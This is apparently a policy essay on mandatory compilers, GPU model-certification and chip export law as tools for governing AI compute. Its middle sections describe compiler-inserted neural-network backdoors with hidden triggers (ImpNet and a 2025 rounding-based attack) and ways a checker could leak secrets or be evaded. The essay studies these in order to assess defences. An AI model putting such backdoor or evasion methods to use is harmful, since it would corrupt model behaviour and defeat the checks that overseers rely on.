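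The limit failed on some RTX 3060s within a month of launch because of a mistake by NVIDIA. By May 2022, about 15 months after the announcement, mining software could run at full speed on the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which made the limit moot. NVIDIA never applied the limit to cards it had already sold, and gaming GPUs remained scarce for most of 2021.

NVIDIA had an easier job than a regulator of AI would have. Ethereum mining used one known algorithm, whereas AI training takes many forms and shares its main operation, matrix multiplication, with inference and scientific computing. But miners were numerous and often anonymous, and they risked little by removing the limit, while a frontier developer would have to worry about whistleblowers and prosecution. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a restriction could never work on large companies, though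 it is better evidence that a vendor shouldn't count on one lasting when its customers earn money by removing it.

### Should GPUs refuse to load unapproved models?

A recent proposal on an online forum would have the GPU check the model instead of the program. The GPU would load a model's weights only if the model had a safety certificate, much as a browser checks a website's certificate before opening an encrypted connection. The aim is to control powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring their use. Since nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, the certificate could instead confirm that the model is the original version, and the GPU would reject copies fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. The check could go in NVIDIA's closed driver and might apply only to very capable models.

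The proposal addresses a risk that a mandatory compiler can't. A compiler normally doesn't receive a model's weights, so it can't tell a fine-tuned copy from the original.

But a GPU receives a model as unlabelled arrays of numbers, often in pieces. If eight GPUs share a weight matrix, each might receive an eighth of it, and the hash of that piece wouldn't match the hash of the whole matrix. People also convert weights to shorter number formats to save memory, which changes nearly every byte. The authority would have to approve each common format and way of splitting the model, or rely on the host's software to identify the model.

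Training is a bigger problem, because no list of approved weights could include a model whose weights are still changing. The rule would need an exemption for training, and anyone with the exemption could produce unapproved weights on the same GPU. Without an exemption, the GPU would be useful only for inference. Researchers who fine-tune models for harmless purposes would face the same problem, as the proposal acknowledges.

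The comparison with website certificates also has two weaknesses. A basic certificate shows only that its holder controls a web address, so a fraudulent site can have one. Browsers also check certificates to protect their own users, who rarely want to turn the check off, whereas someone running a model with its safeguards removed would want to turn off the driver's check and may own the machine where the driver runs.

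A narrower version seems workable. A cloud service that runs models for its customers could compare each model file with an approved list before starting it. This check would need no change to the GPU, and the service could make exceptions for researchers it has vetted. But it wouldn't stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own hardware, which is the main worry behind the proposal.

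### Who would gain, and why might a vendor agree?

Adopting the model would give regulators a checkpoint and give NVIDIA power over anyone who writes compilers or kernels for its chips. Academics, small software companies and open-source projects would lose the most, because they need to try unusual code without asking permission. Large developers would lose some speed and privacy, but they could probably negotiate for their own kernels.

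A vendor that acted alone would also help its competitors. If NVIDIA rejected unsigned kernels, some customers would move to AMD, which attracts developers partly through its openness. If AMD rejected them, it would give up that advantage while still trying to win customers from NVIDIA. Both companies therefore have a reason to wait for a legal requirement that applies to every vendor. A government might also offer an incentive to adopt the model, such as permission to export chips that enforce certain limits.

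Vendors may build some of the technology anyway because customers want it for security. Lindenmeier and colleagues designed their system for robots and other machines where a wrong GPU program could hurt someone. It identifies each kernel by its contents, then checks the kernel and its thread count against a list of what may start at that point in the program. They tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, without special hardware. The robot's owner would write the list and want the check to work. If NVIDIA turned this into a product for data centres, a regulator would need to ask for less new technology, but the check would still have to withstand an owner who wanted to defeat it.

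A vendor would probably prefer to enforce rules about total compute by counting operations. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has performance counters for FLOP and instructions, and that added logic could enforce a maximum set by a licence. Hand-tuned kernels, Triton and old software could keep working, because the counters don't depend on who compiled the code. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter compute on a chip but the weakest against a determined adversary, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and users can reach them through the firmware.

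## Who would control the compiler, and what would its users have to trust?

The chip vendor would control a mandatory compiler by default. Two such vendors, Google and Amazon, compete with some of the developers whose programs they would check. Those developers would have to trust the vendor with their model designs and trust its compiler to add nothing to their programs. Regulators and foreign governments would have to trust the vendor to apply the same rules to everyone. No US or EU law in force in early December 2026 seems to require such a compiler, and the bills closest to passing concern where chips are and who uses them.

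### When the inspector is also a competitor

Google designs TPUs, rents them out and trains its own Gemini models on them. It also owns a stake in Anthropic, one of its largest TPU customers, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. Amazon is in a similar position with Trainium. It rents the chips to Anthropic and has its own Nova models. By the end of 2024, it had committed to invest a total of $8 billion in Anthropic, part of it to be paid later.

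An HLO graph contains much of what AI developers keep secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training compute from its 2023 technical report, citing competition as one reason. Meta did publish the design of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. A rival with the graph of an unpublished design could find the same figures in minutes, along with the number formats and how the developer divides the work across chips.

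A vendor could also abuse its power to refuse workloads. It could hold up a rival's new model for a week and blame a technical problem. It could be lenient with its own models, as Google could when checking Gemini with its own compiler. Amazon might also have reason to be lenient with Anthropic, because finding that Anthropic had broken a rule could cost Amazon rental income and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic.

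Companies sometimes rely on competitors in this way. Netflix has run on Amazon's cloud for years while competing with Amazon's Prime Video. But Amazon can host Netflix without reading its code, whereas a compiler has to read a program to translate it. Apple's App Store is a closer comparison, because Apple sets rules for apps that compete with its own. In March 2024, the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for stopping music-streaming apps, which compete with Apple Music, from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere.

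### Could the vendor check a program without learning about it?

The check could run on the developer's premises and report only whether the program passed. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the same problem for nuclear inspections. They developed equipment that would measure a container of weapons material and show only a red or green light. The host had to be sure that the equipment leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host hadn't rigged it. A compiler that reports only a verdict would have to give the developer and those relying on the verdict the same assurances.

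A vendor could learn a lot from verdicts alone if it can change the rule. Suppose Google wants to know the size of a rival's model. It could set the limit at 500 billion weights, then at 250 or 750 billion depending on the verdict, and keep halving the range. Ten verdicts would give the size of any model under a trillion weights to within a billion. Someone other than the vendor would therefore have to approve changes to the rule.

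A closed checker could also leak information through its signatures. Some signature schemes use a random number, and a malicious checker can choose that number to encode a hidden message. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described channels of this kind in the 1980s. A scheme that always produces the same signature for the same file would remove this channel.

Independent auditors could read the graph instead, so developers would have to trust a neutral body rather than a competitor. But few people outside the vendors understand these compilers well, and designs could also leak from the auditors. The auditors would also have to examine the compiler itself, which would mean about 26 versions a year if Google keeps releasing libtpu every two weeks.

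Another option is to publish the source code of the check. Anyone could then confirm that the same rule applies to Claude and Gemini. Evaders could study the code too, though this matters less for a fixed limit on weights than for a classifier that looks for suspicious patterns. A harder problem is that the rest of the compiler would still be closed. It could skip the check for a favoured customer, and users couldn't easily tell whether the program on their machine was built from the published source.

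### Thompson's compiler

Publishing the whole compiler might not be enough either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords:

1. An attacker changes the C compiler so that it recognises when it is compiling `login` and adds a second password that opens any account. The source code of `login` is clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the change.
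2. The attacker adds another change. When the compiler recognises that it is compiling itself, it inserts both changes into the new copy.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, so reading it cannot reveal the changes. But anyone who uses the installed compiler to build a new compiler from that source gets one that still contains both changes.

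In 2015, developers in China downloaded tampered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, from unofficial sites. The copies added malicious code to every app built with them, including a version of WeChat, and many of the infected apps passed Apple's review. This attack, known as XcodeGhost, worked without Thompson's self-copying step. A dishonest vendor with a closed compiler wouldn't need that step either, because outsiders can't read the compiler's source.

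A malicious AI compiler could skip a check, leak the model's weights, or change what the model does. It writes the instructions that handle the weights, so it could add instructions that copy them to another part of memory for someone to collect.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues built a backdoor of this last kind. They showed that a compiler could add a few operations to a neural network's graph that check the input for a trigger and, when it is present, replace the model's answer with one the attacker has chosen. The trigger is a pattern that would almost never occur by accident. On all other inputs the model behaves as before, because its weights haven't changed.

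Most defences against backdoors examine the training data or the trained model, and both are clean in this attack. Testing the compiled model wouldn't help much either, because a tester would have to find the trigger by chance.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using a compiler that is neither malicious nor modified. Compilers often reorder calculations to make them faster, and the order can affect the result because of rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

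The researchers designed models in which differences like this determine the answer when a trigger is present. The trigger had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterward, on six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. The researchers also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For 31 of them, they found inputs that acted as triggers after compilation, although nobody had planted them.

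The second method is easier for an attacker because it requires control of the model, not the compiler. It would also be a problem for a regulator who tested a model for safety before compilation, since the compiled version could behave differently. This seems to apply to any compiler that reorders arithmetic, whether or not its use is mandatory.

### A compiler fault in Claude

Anthropic's account of an XLA fault, published in September 2025, shows how long a compiler error can go unnoticed even with no attacker involved. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and other code then picks one of the more likely tokens. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast, approximate operation to find the most likely tokens.

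Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32-bit because part of the TPU works faster that way. Because of the difference in rounding, two steps could disagree about which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.

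In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in how XLA compiled the approximate operation. For certain batch sizes and model settings, the operation returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it had also affected some requests to two larger models.

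The fault was hard to find because it came and went depending on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. Two unrelated faults were also degrading Claude's answers in the same weeks, and Anthropic's standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic rolled back its change for Haiku 3.5 in early September. It then switched to an exact operation, which was slightly slower, and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix.

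A check on the HLO graph would have found nothing wrong, because the error arose later in the compiler. This accidental fault puzzled one of Google's most capable customers for over a week, and a deliberate one would probably be even harder for that customer to find.

Anthropic could at least change its own code freely while it looked for the cause. A mandatory compiler could take away some of that freedom. If the chip rejected executables from old compiler versions, for example, a customer who found a fault in a new version couldn't go back to the last one that worked.

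### Rebuilding the compiler to check it

Reproducible builds are the usual defence against a program that doesn't match its source code. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that the same source always produces the same file. Several organisations can then build the program separately and compare hashes. Most packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can now be built this way.

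Google could use this method without publishing libtpu's source. It could show the source to a few auditors, who would build libtpu themselves and confirm that the result matched the file customers download. Customers would still have to trust the auditors about what the source contains.

If all the auditors used the same corrupted compiler, they would all get the same corrupted file. Computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its bytes will differ. The auditor then uses that result to compile the same source. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and was built from that source, the final file should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. An attacker could escape detection only by corrupting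 the second compiler in a compatible way.

These methods can show that a compiler matches its source, but not that the source is correct. In Anthropic's case, nobody had tampered with XLA, and a perfect rebuild would have reproduced the fault.

The best way to find such faults would be to compile the same model with an independent compiler and compare the outputs, but no independent compiler for TPUs is publicly available. A customer can run the model on a GPU or an ordinary processor instead. Different chips normally produce small rounding differences, so the customer has to decide which differences are suspicious. This comparison would catch many accidental faults, but it would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the test inputs would have to include the trigger.

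### The dispute over kill switches and backdoors

NVIDIA has argued against giving anyone remote control over its chips. In an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware," its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a control built permanently into a chip is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted phone calls but let the US government recover the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. Reber rejected the comparison with software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use the software.

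A compiler check that the vendor announces isn't a secret backdoor, but it could still be a single point of failure. An attacker could approve any program by stealing the signing key, or stop customers from compiling by taking over the service. In 2022, hackers stole and leaked two of NVIDIA's expired code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. But NVIDIA's GPUs already depend on its keys for their firmware, so a mandatory compiler would add to a risk that customers already accept.

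China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025, shortly before Reber's post, to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and no public evidence has shown otherwise.

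A mandatory American compiler would give foreign governments a much stronger reason to be suspicious, because it would be able to reject their programs. Those governments could ask for the source code, but a vendor might not want to hand it over, and Thompson's argument suggests that the source alone wouldn't show whether the compiler could be trusted.

### Would such controls reduce trade or allow more of it?

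Buyers who distrust a chip can look for another supplier. Even location tracking, which is much less intrusive than a compiler check, has raised this concern. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives say mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would leave more of the world market to Chinese competitors.

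China is a poor test of this claim. NVIDIA's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026, according to a company statement cited in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But US export limits and China's support for its own chipmakers would have reduced sales anyway, so it is hard to say how much the fear of backdoors contributed.

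Supporters argue that chip security mechanisms could increase trade. A government has less reason to refuse a sale if it can verify how the buyer uses the chips. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) states that such mechanisms could make smuggling easier to detect, which would allow more flexible export controls and "larger shipments" to more countries.

The US has already made a bargain of this kind, using paperwork and inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, opened a route for some chip sales to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to BIS documents, applicants must name remote users who are based in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. The buyer must screen its customers. An independent laboratory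 must test each shipment to confirm what the chips are capable of, but nobody checks what they later compute.

A similar argument applies to agreements between rival states. A government is more likely to limit its own training runs if it can verify that others are doing the same, but both sides have to trust the compiler used for verification. One side may suspect that the compiler spies on it, and the other that it contains a hidden exemption for the vendor's own country. Both suspicions are hard to dispel if the compiler is closed.

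Lennart Heim, who studies AI chip governance, argues on his own website that software can achieve some of what people want from hardware mechanisms. This seems most convincing for cloud services, where the provider controls the machine and the customer can't remove the software. It is less convincing for a state that owns its chips and wants to cheat.

NVIDIA's recent conduct fits Heim's argument fairly well. In December 2025, it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country they are in. A year later, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the software can track the chips' location for US government audits. NVIDIA had earlier objected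 to built-in controls partly because owners couldn't opt out of them, but these neoclouds can't opt out of Fleet Intelligence if they want to keep buying from NVIDIA.

### What the law requires

The legal instruments closest to a compiler mandate concern a chip's location, the identity of its users, or the workload. None of those below explicitly requires a compiler check.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it concerns |
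|---|---|---|
| US Chip Security Act | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law | Location |
| US AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law | Customers |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Customers, with an exception for one kind of workload |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Not law | Customers |
| US proposal for cloud providers to report large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never made final | Customers and workloads |
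| US export controls on chip-related software | In force | Customers and destinations |
| US export control on model weights | Removed in November 2026 | Customers and destinations, triggered by training compute |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Workloads, through what developers declare |

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that detects whether someone has diverted them to a country such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0. The committee's version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to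 attach the bill to the defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic inspections. A compiler could conceivably count as such software if it contacted the vendor and revealed where it was running. But the customer can compile on one continent and run the program on another, so the compiler's location is weak evidence of the chip's location.

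The Commerce Department would have a year after the bill becomes law to require a basic mechanism. It could require a stronger one later, but Rehman calculates that this might take about four years. Even the stronger mechanism would be meant to detect diversion, and reading the user's programs wouldn't help much with that.

NVIDIA may find the basic requirement easier to meet than its trade association has suggested. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's demands "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet the demands, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this.

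**The rule on remote access** covers Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 19 November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, which, running at 40% of their top speed, would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

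This limit applies to the amount of computing power available to the customer, whatever the customer does with it. Data centres must identify their customers and those customers' owners. The rule also covers customers who train models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A compiler couldn't enforce that part, because the graph doesn't show who will receive the finished model.

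One exception does depend on the workload. No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports this to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exception excludes systems designed or used to generate new content.

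A compile record could provide some evidence for such a report. Many recommender systems look up entries in enormous tables of users and products, and these lookups would be visible in the graph. But some newer systems use the same transformer design as language models, and a compiler might not be able to tell them apart. For now, BIS relies on the exporter's report.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clearer authority. WilmerHale sees the lack of that law as a reason to doubt whether BIS can impose every part of the rule.

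**Export controls on software** could affect a vendor's compiler more directly. The remote-access rule covers software related to the controlled chips, though whether a particular compiler counts would depend on how BIS classifies it. US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone may freely download and share, so AMD's open-source compiler would probably fall outside them. These controls limit who may receive a program but don't require the program to inspect anything. But BIS can attach conditions to individual licences, so it could probably ask a foreign data centre to keep compile records without a new law.

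The same November rule removed a control that did depend on training compute. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS had already announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule.

A January 2024 proposal came closer to monitoring workloads. It would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models with potentially dangerous capabilities. A provider could have used a compiler to help identify such training runs, but the proposal didn't require it to.

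**The EU AI Act** is the only instrument in force here that sets duties according to how much computation was used to train a model. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. They must also document the compute they used. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and it can request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Developers don't need a compiler to work out their compute, because they can estimate it from the number of chips and hours used, or from the size of the model and its training data.

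Foster plans to go beyond location tracking next year. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), his next bill would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Such processors would be much closer to the hardware that a binding compiler needs, although the licence would control whether a chip may operate, not which programs it may run.
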